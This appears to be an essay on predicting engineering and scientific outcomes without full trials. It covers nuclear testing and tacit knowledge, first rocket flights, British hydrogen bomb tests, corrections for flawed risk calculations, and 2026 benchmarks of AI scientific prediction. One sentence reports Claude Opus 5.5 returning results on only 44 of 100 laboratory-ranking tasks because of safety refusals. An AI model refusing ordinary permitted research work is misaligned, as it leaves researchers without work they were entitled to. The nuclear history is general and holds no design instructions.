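Whether an explosive test would help depends on the suspected fault. A single test could expose an error common to every warhead of one type, which inspections may miss. It would be a poor way to find a defect that affects one warhead in ten, because the warhead chosen would probably be sound.

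Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, objects for a different reason. He argues that renewed American testing would give Russia and China an excuse to test and catch up with the United States, which has conducted far more tests and has better computational tools. His argument depends on the assumption that Russian and Chinese designers would learn things from explosions that they cannot work out on their computers. It supports the moratorium, but it also implies that full tests are very valuable to a country that has conducted fewer of them.

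Three days after the president announced his order, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that the planned tests were "non-critical explosions", according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Says U.S. Will Resume Nuclear Testing* (2025). CNN reported that the agency had no plans for nuclear explosions, and that its officials had written a memo listing other ways they check the weapons, such as simulations and test flights of warheads without explosives.

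The government has kept open the option of explosive testing, however. In March 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, said that the government had made no decision on a testing programme, and he did not rule out full underground explosions (Landay and Lewis, *Top US official does not rule out resuming underground nuclear weapons tests*, 2026). In May Senator Jacky Rosen asked Wright to promise that there would be no explosive test, and he replied that the decision belonged to the president (Office of Senator Jacky Rosen, *Rosen Pushes Energy Secretary to Admit Explosive Nuclear Testing is Not Needed*, 2026). Official policy allows up to 36 months to prepare a test, and the National Academies found in 2012 that complying with safety and environmental rules would take longer than restoring the equipment.

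The administration justifies the order partly by accusing Russia and China of secret tests, which both deny. In February 2026 it accused China of a low-yield test on 22 June 2020, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*. *The CTBT at 30*, a speech by the Arms Control Association's director on 9 October 2026, describes the seismic evidence as inconclusive. By then the United States had threatened to resume explosive tests but had not done so. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that week that the two countries were discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites. On 30 September the United States had set off an underground explosion in Nevada, which NNSA (2026) described as chemical and intended to improve the detection of other countries' tests.

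### Tacit knowledge

The people who designed and tested the current warheads are leaving the workforce. A designer who was 30 during the last American test is now 64. Their reports and data will remain, but some of their knowledge may be lost.

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the University of Edinburgh sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi distinguished explicit knowledge, which people can write down in words or symbols, from tacit knowledge, which nobody has written down and perhaps nobody can. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definitions. People acquire tacit knowledge by practising, usually alongside others who already have it.

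They argued that weapons design depends heavily on such knowledge. Designers have to judge which simplifications in a calculation are harmless and how far a new design can safely depart from an old one, and junior designers learn this partly from senior colleagues who review their proposals. If design and testing stopped for long enough, these skills could be lost as the people who had them died. A later generation would then have to reinvent much of the work, even if it had the documents, so nuclear weapons could be partly "uninvented".

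The Manhattan Project offers some support for MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument. Summarizing it in The Independent, they recalled that the physicists at first expected the difficulty to lie in producing the nuclear material, not in turning it into a bomb. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because its task would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. The theory left a great deal undone, but this history doesn't show how much of the missing knowledge was impossible to write down.

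The Nth Country Experiment is an obvious reply. Three physicists with no weapons experience produced a design that experts accepted, apparently in a few years and without an apprenticeship, so a future team could presumably recover a good deal of lost knowledge too. That team would also know from the start that a bomb was possible, even if the skills to build one had been forgotten.

But the reply applies mainly to design. According to the National Security Archive, the final plans were detailed enough for a machine shop to make the device, but no shop tried. Any skill missing from the plans would have become apparent only when someone tried to build it. Frank, who called the experiment a success, also doubted that a few stolen pages could give someone the ability to make a bomb. He said most technical people would consider transferring knowledge and understanding much more difficult.

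Another reply is that tacit knowledge may matter less than the other obstacles. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, Dennis lists some of what a country needs for a nuclear weapon, including nuclear material, specialists, money and institutions that can manage a huge construction project, then asks how essential tacit knowledge is by comparison. The National Security Archive considers access to the nuclear material the most significant barrier. A country that cannot get the material will fail whether or not its designers have the right skills, so the slow spread of nuclear weapons is weak evidence for MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument.

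The American moratorium has not properly tested the argument either, because the weapons laboratories have continued to practise through simulations, experiments and warhead maintenance. The government pays for this work partly to keep the workforce ready for a possible test. If the laboratories remain competent, that may be because this work preserves the old skills, because new designers have learned different ones, or because tacit knowledge was never so important. Some kinds of decline would show up only in a full nuclear test. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling an entire weapons complex, along with its materials and institutions, which suggests that forgetting would require much more than an end to explosions.

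An AI that learned engineering only from documents would begin with the explicit part of this knowledge. It might work out some of the rest by reasoning, as the three physicists presumably did, and it could preserve a designer's judgement if someone recorded enough examples of it. But it would have trouble estimating how much was still missing. Even Wigner, who knew the physics as well as almost anyone, thought designing the bomb would be too easy to be worth Teller's time.

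## How often first attempts work, and how to allow for a flawed calculation

People remember Wigner's advice to Teller, and Castle Bravo, because the mistakes were striking. To find out how often first attempts fail, we have to count a whole class of them, including the ones nobody remembers. First launches of new orbital rockets are the most useful class because there have been dozens and launches are hard to hide.

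### First flights of new rockets

*ISAR Spectrum maiden failure*, an analysis by the launch and satellite tracking company Slingshot, covers 40 first attempts by new rocket types to reach orbit between 2010 and March 2025. Eighteen of them, or 45%, failed. With so few flights, the underlying failure rate could be anywhere from about 29% to 62%. Among rockets of all kinds, only eight of 259 orbital launch attempts in 2024 failed, or 3%, according to Slingshot's *2024 launch failure rate improves despite late losses*.

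The record before 2010 was similar. *Our rockets always blow up* (Day, 2006) counted one first flight for each family of rockets since Sputnik and found 25 successes, 2 partial successes and 21 failures. Seradata's *Maiden flights are becoming more reliable* (2013) reported that 3 of 10 brand-new rockets had failed on their first flights since 2000, compared with half since 1990. But ten flights are too few to establish a trend, and Slingshot's later count, from the same database, puts the failure rate near half again.

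Slingshot also followed the new rockets through their next few flights.

| Flight | Failures | Flights | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 | 40 | 45% |
| Second | 7 | 26 | 27% |
| Third | 1 | 18 | 6% |
| Fourth | 2 | 13 | 15% |
| Fifth | 0 | 12 | 0% |

The builders learned from full trials, but some of the improvement comes from rockets that failed once and never flew again. Two American rockets, Terran 1 and RS-1, lower the success rate for first flights but not for later ones for this reason. Rockets could also fail after a successful first flight. China's Long March 5 and Europe's Vega-C both reached orbit on their first flight and failed on their second.

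Hill (2006), in *First flight success isn't the whole story*, objected that Day had mixed rockets built from scratch with rockets derived from earlier vehicles. The builder's experience matters in Slingshot's list too. Twelve of the rockets were a private company's first attempt to reach orbit, and nine of those failed. All five new Long March rockets, whose state-owned manufacturer had decades of experience, succeeded. (The list omits a few successful newcomers, such as China's Hyperbola-1 in 2019 and Ceres-1 in 2020, so the true failure rate for newcomers is probably somewhat below 75%.)

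The count also depends on what we call a failure. Slingshot lists the first flight of Europe's Ariane 6 in July 2024 as a failure, while Payload's *Q1 2025 Global Orbital Launch Attempts by Country* (2025) calls it a partial one. Slingshot counts the January 2025 flight of New Glenn, an American rocket, as a success, although it reached orbit but lost the booster its builders had hoped to land. In March 2025 the German rocket Spectrum fell into the sea after about 30 seconds, and the head of the company that built it called the launch "a great success". He may have meant it, since he wanted flight data and had not expected to reach orbit.

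First flights later in 2025 also had mixed results. Australia's Eris and South Korea's HANBIT-Nano failed soon after lift-off. China's Zhuque-3 and Long March 12A reached orbit, but their boosters were lost during recovery attempts.

### Each country's first nuclear test

Eight countries have openly tested nuclear weapons. The table gives published yields in kilotons. Britain's figure comes from The National Archives' *Atomic Weapons Research Establishment and Predecessors*, and several of the others are disputed.

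| Country | First test | Yield (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | 21–25 |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | 22 |
| Britain | October 1952 | 25 |
| France | February 1960 | about 70 |
| China | October 1964 | 22 |
| India | May 1974 | 8–12 |
| Pakistan | May 1998 | about 10 (Pakistan claimed about 40) |
| North Korea | October 2006 | 0.5–2 |

Only North Korea's first test was clearly weak. North Korea reportedly told China shortly beforehand to expect about 4 kilotons. Most outside estimates were below 1 kiloton, although a German institute at first put the yield at 2 and Russia's government suggested 5 to 15. Such estimates rely mainly on the strength of the seismic waves, which also depends on the rock and the depth of the explosion. The country's second test, in 2009, yielded roughly 2 to 5 kilotons, and estimates for its sixth, in 2017, range from about 140 to 250.

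If success means any nuclear explosion, all eight countries succeeded at the first attempt. If it means a yield within a factor of two of the prediction, North Korea probably failed and the United States did too, since Trinity released five or six times the yield predicted as most probable. Most of the other governments have not published a forecast we could check.

The eight tests were also far from independent. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, passed secrets to the Soviet Union, whose first bomb closely followed the American one. William Penney, who led the British programme, and several members of his team had worked on the Manhattan Project and "knew what to do", according to *Britain's Thermonuclear Bluff* in the London Review of Books. China received Soviet help until about 1960. Several of these teams were partly repeating an experiment whose result they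 already knew, so the eight successes are weaker evidence that a first bomb is likely to work than they would be if the teams had been isolated.

### Britain's hydrogen bomb tests

British scientists had less to copy when they turned to the hydrogen bomb. An American law of 1946 had largely cut them off from American designs. In Operation Grapple, they carried out nine nuclear tests in the Pacific in 1957 and 1958, and the first hydrogen bombs fell well short of their intended yield.

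| Test | Expected yield (megatons) | Measured yield (megatons) |
|---|---|---|
| Grapple 1, 15 May 1957 | about 1 | 0.3 |
| Grapple 3, 19 June 1957 | 1 (the goal) | 0.2 |
| Grapple X, 8 November 1957 | about 1 | 1.8 |
| Grapple Y, 28 April 1958 | about 3 | about 3 |

The prediction for Grapple 1 comes from Military Wiki's *Operation Grapple*, which is not a strong source, but the prediction matches the government's stated aim. The table leaves out Grapple 2, a large fission bomb that yielded 0.7 to 0.8 megatons, and the four smaller tests that ended the series. Maclellan writes in *Grappling with the Bomb* (2017) that the government ordered more tests because the first three had failed to reach 1 megaton.

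*A Very British Nuclear Conspiracy*, an article from the British defence institute RUSI, reports that Penney blamed part of Grapple 1's low yield on "one stupid mistake" that had reduced the yield by perhaps 100 kilotons. The scientists tried to correct the design, but Grapple 3 yielded even less. Even after a full trial, they could not predict the effect of their correction.

Grapple X then exceeded its predicted yield by about 80%, a large error but within the range of errors in the Castle tests. *Tribunal's Decision and Reasons* (2016), a First-tier Tribunal ruling on pension claims by British test veterans, quotes an official review that found no case in which "hazard [arose] from unexpectedly high yield". The planners' safety margins evidently covered the error. By Grapple Y, after four full trials in the series, the scientists could predict the yield closely.

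On 17 May 1957 Aubrey Jones, the minister responsible, told the press that preliminary results from Grapple 1 were "in the megaton range". The first estimate was 0.5 megatons, and within days the scientists had revised it to 0.3. Jones advised the prime minister against correcting the statement, and the government withheld the true yield until 1993. Officials later explained that "the megaton range" began at a few hundred kilotons, a definition that Grapple 1 and Grapple 3 nearly met. The 1992 *London Review of Books* article treats the announcements as a deliberate bluff. RUSI disagrees, arguing from archive documents that ministers celebrated too early and then covered up their embarrassment. Either way, anyone who relied on the government's statements in 1980 would have counted both tests as successes.

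### Why the rates differ

Countries did much better with their first nuclear tests than companies have done with their first rockets, but this doesn't show that bombs are easier to predict. A bomb that releases a third of the expected energy still makes a large explosion, while a rocket that reaches 200 km but is 2% short of orbital speed falls back into the atmosphere before completing an orbit. Day points out that rockets also have very small structural margins, and that a rocket that loses an engine crashes, whereas an aircraft can often glide to a landing.

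A 45% failure rate also partly reflects how much risk the builders accepted, because they chose when to try. A government staking its prestige on one nuclear test will usually wait until its scientists are confident, while a private company with limited money may prefer to launch early and learn from any failure.

The counts miss some failures. In August 2024 the first stage of RFA One, another German rocket, exploded during a ground engine test. This does not count as a failed first flight because the rocket never took off. A project that runs out of money before its first launch is missing for the same reason. A country could also hide a small nuclear test that failed.

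Above all, every builder in these classes had tested components extensively. Rocket companies fire their engines on the ground hundreds of times, and weapons laboratories measure nuclear properties and test non-nuclear parts. The rates therefore don't measure what reasoning alone can achieve. An equally skilled team without those tests would presumably have done worse, but the counts don't show how much worse, or to what extent better reasoning could make up for the missing tests.

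### The chance that the argument is wrong

Counts are still useful for correcting a calculation. Engineers often estimate a rocket's chance of failure by adding up the ways its parts can fail. In *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, Cross, of NASA, and Vesely, a NASA retiree, write that new rockets have failed significantly more often on early flights than such estimates predicted. They explain that the estimates typically describe a mature rocket, from which testing and flight experience have already removed many faults.

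Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a general way to make this kind of correction. A calculated risk assumes that the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the bad outcome and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A),

where P(X | A) means the probability of X if A is true. Suppose that a calculation puts the risk of an accident at one in a million, that there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and that the risk is 1% if it is. Then

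P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001,

or about one in 10,000. That is a hundred times the calculated risk, and 99% of it comes from the second term. A better simulation that reduced the calculated figure to one in a billion would hardly change the total. If the calculated risk were 10%, however, the correction would be negligible.

Suppose, for illustration, that engineers calculate a 2% chance of failure for each new rocket, but 45% fail. By the same formula, the calculations would have to be flawed for about 44% of the rockets, even if every rocket with a flawed calculation failed.

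Both extra numbers are hard to estimate for a particular device. Ord and colleagues looked for evidence on P(not A) in other fields. One study estimated that journals would retract 0.1 to 1% of biomedical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong, and a sample of papers in two leading journals contained errors in about 11% of the statistical results. These rates measure different things, since many of the statistical errors were harmless slips in rounding or copying, whereas a retracted paper usually has a serious flaw. Many serious flaws also never lead to a retraction. A 1% chance that a long and unusual engineering argument is flawed is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

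Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into errors in the theory, in the model and in the calculation. They class Castle Bravo as an error in the model, because the physics was known but the model left out a reaction. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because of an error in calculation: one team's software used imperial units and another's expected metric ones. Verification alone could have caught the mistake in units, but not the missing reaction.

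The other number, P(X | not A), is even less certain. In the example, changing it from 1% to 0.1% reduces the total to about one in 90,000, and changing it to 10% raises the total to about one in 1,000. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. Before the RHIC, an American particle collider, began operating, physicists calculated that the chance of its creating a form of matter that would destroy the earth was below two in a billion per year. Their argument had around 30 steps. With a chance of error of only one in 10,000 per step, the chance of at least one error is

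1 − 0.9999³⁰ ≈ 0.3%,

far larger than the calculated risk. After the collider had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom did find a flaw. The argument had relied partly on the earth's survival so far, which is weak evidence, because nobody would be here to observe the opposite. But their corrected calculation gave an even lower risk, below one in a trillion per year.

The physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of still smaller probabilities, below 10⁻⁴⁰, at a conference in Oxford, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a paper on how courts should handle such cases. The argument may well be sound, but no human argument is reliable enough to justify that figure as an overall probability. Ord's doubts about the calculation that a bomb could not ignite the atmosphere rest on the same reasoning.

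A common objection is that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without any plausible mechanism, not dropping it seems just as likely to be disastrous, so the two risks cancel. This works for pencils, but it doesn't settle the harder cases in which someone has proposed a mechanism that experts think very unlikely. The formula doesn't supply a value for P(X | not A) in those cases, but using it requires people to state one openly instead of treating it as zero.

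### Many untested steps

New devices usually depend on many predictions at once. If each of n steps works with probability p, and the steps are independent, the probability that all of them work is pⁿ. At 95% each,

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% and 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 8%.

If a new rocket had fifty independent, equally reliable steps and a 55% chance of success, about the rate in Slingshot's count, each step would already have a 98.8% chance of working. Raising the rocket's chance of success to 90% would require about 99.8% on each step.

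But the steps are often not independent. Several of them may rely on the same measurement, computer code or assumption, so they tend to be right or wrong together. Let s be the chance of a shared mistake that ruins everything, and e the chance of a separate mistake in each step. The chance of complete success is

(1 − s)(1 − e)ⁿ.

The table keeps each step at 95% and changes only how much of the risk is shared.

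| Shared risk, s | Ten steps | Fifty steps |
|---|---|---|
| none | 60% | 8% |
| 3% | 79% | 34% |
| 5% (all of it) | 95% | 95% |

Shared causes of failure therefore help when every step has to work, and multiplying the steps' individual chances of success gives too low a figure. They hurt when only one of several parts has to work, as with backups. Two backups that each fail 5% of the time will both fail in only 0.25% of cases if they are independent, but in 5% of cases if they always fail together. On the first flight of Ariane 5 in 1996, the main navigation computer and its backup ran the same software, left over from an earlier rocket. Both shut down within a fraction of a second of each other, and the rocket was lost.

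Checks on a calculation, like backups, are less useful if they can all fail for the same reason. Ord and colleagues recommend having different people repeat the calculations and checking whether other theories and models independently predict the same risk. An AI could easily repeat a calculation thousands of times, but copies of one model were trained on the same records, so they may all make the same mistake.

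Steps can also interfere with each other, so multiplying their separate chances of success gives too high an estimate. Each of the X-43A's modelling errors was tolerable by itself, but together they destroyed the vehicle.

A margin improves the odds by making some mistakes harmless. If a margin can absorb four out of five mistakes, each step's chance of failure falls from 5% to 1%, and the chance that all fifty steps work rises from 8% to about 61%. In the formula for flawed arguments, a margin reduces P(X | not A), because the device may survive even if the calculation was wrong. This benefit disappears if a single mistake can exceed the margin, as happened with the satellites that Starfish Prime damaged.

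Component tests instead reduce the chance that a prediction is wrong in the first place. Suppose that engineers test forty of the fifty steps and raise each of those to 99.5%, while the other ten stay at 95%. The chance of complete success is then

0.995⁴⁰ × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 49%.

Most of the remaining risk comes from the ten untested steps. These are likely to be the hardest to reproduce on the ground, so even 95% may be too high for them.

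## What AI systems can predict without running the experiment

Researchers can measure what reasoning alone achieves more directly with an AI than with counts of rockets and bombs, which cannot isolate it. They give the AI a description of an experiment whose result it has not seen, let it read and calculate, and compare its prediction with the measured result. Most of these studies date from 2025 and 2026. Few involve machines, so they provide more evidence about the separate parts of a prediction than about reactors or aircraft.

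### Calculations with every input stated

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and a physicist from a neighbouring field much longer. Many were variations on published calculations, changed enough that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one. The AI agents worked without hints, could write and run programs, and had to give a final answer that the organisers could check.

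With access to the web, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems at an average cost of about $2.30 each, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. Without the web, both solved 46, which suggests that the models have memorised much of the literature. GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have made several more mistakes, but when the experts checked again, they found that the errors were all in their own solutions.

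One of the problems concerns axions, hypothetical particles that might turn into light inside a solid. The solver must assume an ordinary non-magnetic material at zero temperature, with no external electric field and only one kind of interaction. The organisers then added the material's refractive index, the axion's speed and every other value the calculation needs. Because the assumptions already determine which effects to include, the solver only has to find the method of solution, and the AI's result there is excellent.

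If someone had turned the Hanford reactor into a problem of this type in 1943 and listed only the neutron absorbers then known, the correct answer would have been that the reactor keeps running. A problem that included xenon-135 and its cross-section would have already contained the discovery.

In another problem, closer to engineering, a fluid flows over a flat plate at a Reynolds number of 160,000, and the solver has to find the size of the disturbances that develop above the plate. The expected solution simulates the flow. GPT-6 Astra got the answer with only two virtual processors and 4 gigabytes of memory. But the computing needed for a full turbulence calculation grows as the cube of the Reynolds number, so an airliner's wing at 10 million would need about 62.5³, or 240,000, times as much as a comparable flow at 160,000, however skilled the AI is at setting up the calculation.

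The one problem that no agent solved gave a curve and asked for a differential equation that would produce it. Wheeler did something similar at Hanford when he worked out from the reactor's falling and recovering power which substance was responsible. But a single failure is weak evidence, especially since Chandra and colleagues concede that the solution involves some play on the terms in the question. They also point out that physicists reach a well-defined calculation only late in their work, after building a theory and deciding what to ask of it.

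### The Navier–Stokes proof

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had settled a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Quanta Magazine reports that 10,000 agents worked on the proof and that a computer has checked it in Lean, a language for formal proofs. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* proves that, for any positive viscosity, an outside force can drive a fluid from rest to unlimited speed within a finite time, while the fluid's total kinetic energy stays below a fixed limit.

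The limit on the energy shows why no engineer will see such a flow. A volume V of fluid with density ρ, moving at speed v, has the kinetic energy

E = ½ ρ V v².

If the fluid's kinetic energy E cannot exceed a fixed limit, the volume V of the fastest fluid must shrink at least as fast as 1/v² once that limit is reached, where v is its speed. When the speed rises a thousandfold, the fastest fluid can fill at most a millionth of its former volume, a cubic millimetre instead of a litre. If the speed keeps rising, the region eventually becomes smaller than the gaps between molecules, where equations that treat a fluid as continuous no longer apply. The equations would have failed even earlier, because they also assume that the fluid cannot be compressed, which is inaccurate near the speed of sound. Plus' *Has AI cracked $1m maths problem?* explains that the equations can "break" in this sense.

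A proof that one flow develops a singularity does not give an engineer the drag on a wing in another flow. Cook wrote in *Navier-Stokes in the news* that the prize problem concerns theoretical properties "of little interest in practice", and that people have solved the equations numerically for decades. An expert quoted in Physics World's *Neural networks discover unstable singularities in fluid systems* said that finding a singularity in the simpler Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, would not settle whether the Navier–Stokes equations represent the real world.

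The check in Lean is the most complete kind of verification, but validation would still require measurements of a fluid. Even so, the proof is strong evidence that AI can do long, original work on problems that can be solved by reasoning alone.

### Rankings of laboratory results

AI agents do much worse when the answer comes from a laboratory. In *Science Prediction Universe*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents descriptions of real experiments in chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine, and asked them to rank the candidates in each experiment by a measured result, such as the yield of a reaction under different conditions. The agents had up to eight hours, a graphics processor and web access, but were not allowed to use the original study. A hundred of the tasks came from recent papers and 16 from unpublished experiments.

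The score for each ranking is a correlation. Without ties it is

score = 1 − 6 Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of candidates and d is the difference between a candidate's predicted and measured places. A perfect ranking scores 1, random rankings average 0, and a reversed one scores −1. If an agent ranks five candidates but exchanges the first with the third and the fourth with the fifth, Σd² is 10 and the score is 0.5.

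Even the best average on the published experiments was slightly lower than that. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.48, but safety refusals left it with results on only 44 of the 100 tasks. GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.43 on all 100, and the weakest model averaged 0.23. A typical run put 64% of the pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Tu and colleagues had made the published set difficult on purpose, by avoiding experiments in which the results simply rose or fell with one quantity and by taking GPT-6 Astra's trial scores into account. They did not select the unpublished experiments by difficulty for AI, and twelve of the thirteen systems beat random rankings on them, which they could not have done by recalling the results.

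The scores depended heavily on what the experimenters had measured. All thirteen systems ranked a group of salt solutions like those in batteries almost perfectly by electrical conductivity, with scores from 0.89 to 0.95. But the scores ran from −0.55 to 0.07 for the range of voltages that the same kind of solution withstands before it reacts. A plausible reason is that conductivity depends largely on familiar properties of the solvents, which an AI can look up, whereas the voltage range depends on reactions at the electrodes. The scores alone do not prove this explanation.

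More computing did not help. GPT-6 Astra ran about five times as long at its highest effort as at medium effort and did no better. The agents often computed the wrong quantity with great care. In one task, they had to rank eight boron compounds by how efficiently they fluoresce. A molecule that has absorbed light can emit it again or lose the energy in another way. If it emits at a rate k and loses energy otherwise at a rate l, its efficiency is

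k ÷ (k + l).

A molecule with an emission rate of k = 1 and a loss rate of l = 0.1 is 91% efficient, while one with k = 2 and l = 2 emits twice as fast but is only 50% efficient. All thirteen agents spent between 4.7 and 8 hours on quantum-chemical calculations. The four that ranked the compounds mainly by the strength of the emission scored between −0.50 and 0.17, and the five that ranked them by the competing losses scored between 0.55 and 0.88. The first group's rankings left out the losses, and calculating k more precisely would not have corrected for that.

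The agents also tended to make the same mistakes, much as the Castle forecasts shared an error. Their rankings agreed more closely with each other (0.52) than with the measurements (0.33). Averaging the rankings gave a better result than the average submission, so the mistakes were partly independent, but agreement among thirteen models is still far weaker evidence than thirteen separate measurements.

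In 63 cases, an agent predicted the score it would get. The predictions were too high by 0.20 on average and hardly related to the real scores. The agents had typically varied the numbers within their chosen method to see how much the ranking changed, without checking whether the method measured the right thing. In terms of Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's formula, they had estimated the chance of error assuming the argument was sound.

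### Experts who know which results they can predict

People find such predictions hard too. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked AI models and human specialists in the relevant subfields 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Some questions were multiple choice, and others required a number or an explanation. The models answered 14 to 26% correctly and the specialists about 20%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro leads Scale AI's *SciPredict* leaderboard with 25%, but the leaderboard includes no models from after early 2026, so current ones may well do better.

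The specialists were much better than the models at judging which of their own answers to trust. Both rated how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. The specialists were right about 5% of the time on the questions they rated least feasible and about 80% of the time on those they rated most feasible. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave. The models did better on the questions that the specialists rated feasible, so some results were easier to predict, but the models' own ratings did not identify which.

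A laboratory can save money by skipping experiments if it knows which predictions to trust. If its specialists can pick out ten of 100 planned experiments whose results they predict with 80% accuracy, it can skip those ten and expect about two wrong predictions. An AI that is right on 20% of the questions, with no sign of which 20%, does not let the laboratory safely skip any experiments.

In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap with questions about future advances. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right 79% of the time when it chose which of several approaches would lead to an advance. When it predicted whether a described advance would happen at all, it was right 49% of the time, and always answering "no" would have scored 57%. These questions test physical prediction less directly, because the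 answer also depends on what researchers choose to work on and when they publish.

### Experiments on AI itself

Researchers have more data on predictions in AI research, where experiments are cheap and quick. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had AI models propose 288 changes to machine-learning programs, then asked five models to predict how much each change would raise or lower the program's score. Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the changes, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results (R² = 0.49).

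That is already useful for choosing among ideas. Under a simple statistical model, the idea a forecaster ranks highest yields, on average, a fraction √R² of the gain from the best idea, or 70% when R² is 0.49.

Bansal and colleagues also report that every model underestimated large changes. When they plotted predicted against actual changes, the line for Claude Opus 5.5 had a slope of 0.61. Some underestimation is expected, because an unsure forecaster should stay closer to the average. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would have a slope equal to R², here 0.49, so Claude Opus 5.5 was if anything slightly too bold. Unlike the laboratory rankings, its predictions improved with more reasoning, with R² rising from 0.35 at the lowest setting to 0.49 at the highest.

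In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), a specially trained system picked the better of two AI research ideas 64.4% of the time, far ahead of human experts, and did almost as well on unpublished ideas. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments and learn from the results, while another AI did the programming. It compared the models with the best attempt on each task from a group of 24 human experts. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same score with 2.3 times less computing, or about 17 hours where an expert would need 40. The test had only eight tasks, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 4.4.

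Jaffe and Sherburn also tested prediction separately. They gave models the earlier results from a series of experiments and asked them to predict the next score, 1,173 times in all. A naive forecaster would repeat the last score. An ideal forecaster would still make some errors, because training the same program twice gives slightly different results. The best models had closed about half the gap between these two forecasters, and if the trend continues, models will have closed 90% of it by about October 2030. Models were still worse than the experts at judging whether an improvement was real. The strongest human competitors began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

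AI research differs from the rest of engineering because what is being tested is a computer program. An AI with enough computing power can run the full trial and correct its prediction, so a poor prediction wastes some computing time. An agent that designs a rocket without a test site has only its prediction to rely on.

### Designs checked in simulation

Simonds (2025), in *LLMs for Engineering*, had AI models design high-powered hobby rockets to reach a chosen altitude or land at a chosen spot, and tested the designs only in a detailed flight simulation. The leading models of early 2025 had a good deal of engineering knowledge, but they made poor use of the simulation results when revising their designs and ended up below human level. A far smaller model, trained on the simulator by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, beat both the larger models and the human experts.

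Models have improved so much since then that the first finding may be out of date. The second probably still holds, because an AI can practise on a simulator far more often than anyone could launch rockets. But this practice teaches the AI to produce designs that work in the simulator. If the simulator underestimates drag, a rocket that reaches exactly 1,000 metres in every simulation will fall short in a real launch.

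Searching through many designs makes this problem worse. Suppose that 1,000 designs are equally good, and that the simulator's estimate of each one is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5%. The design that looks best is then usually one whose estimate is too high, by about 16% on average. With only ten designs, the average would be about 8%. An AI that can search faster than human engineers therefore has a greater need for an independent check on the design it selects.

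Engineers can also replace the simulation with a neural network trained on its results, as the ignition forecasters did in 2022. The network can be very accurate for cases like those in its training data, but it is unreliable outside that range. A network trained on aircraft at low speed has no examples of the extra drag from shock waves near the speed of sound, yet its predictions there may look as precise as the rest. Biologists are attempting something similar with "virtual cells", learned models that predict how a cell will respond to a drug. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), these models still require experimental validation.

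### Guessing at missing facts

An AI that cannot measure a missing number should at least recognise that it does not know the number. *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, lets models decline to answer and deducts points for wrong answers. The firm defines the hallucination rate as the share of questions a model answers wrongly, out of all those it does not answer correctly.

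Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One has a hallucination rate of 50% and guesses wrongly on 20 of the other 40 questions, so 25% of its 80 answers are wrong. The other has a rate of 10% and guesses wrongly on only 4, so about 6% of its 64 answers are wrong.

A model can have a low rate without knowing much. In one ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, while the most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.1, answered 67% of the questions correctly. The test also covers only recorded facts. Castle Bravo's designers faced a harder problem, because they did not think of lithium-7's contribution as an unknown. A model could decline every question it cannot answer and still overlook a quantity that nobody has asked about.

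### Written answers and work by hand

An AI that cannot run experiments could still direct people who can, so it matters how well its advice works when they follow it in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups worked on the same laboratory procedures for eight weeks with internet access, and one group could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025.

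Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the main sequence of work, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. People with AI tended to get further through the intermediate steps, and when the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6, so AI could have slightly hindered people or helped them substantially.

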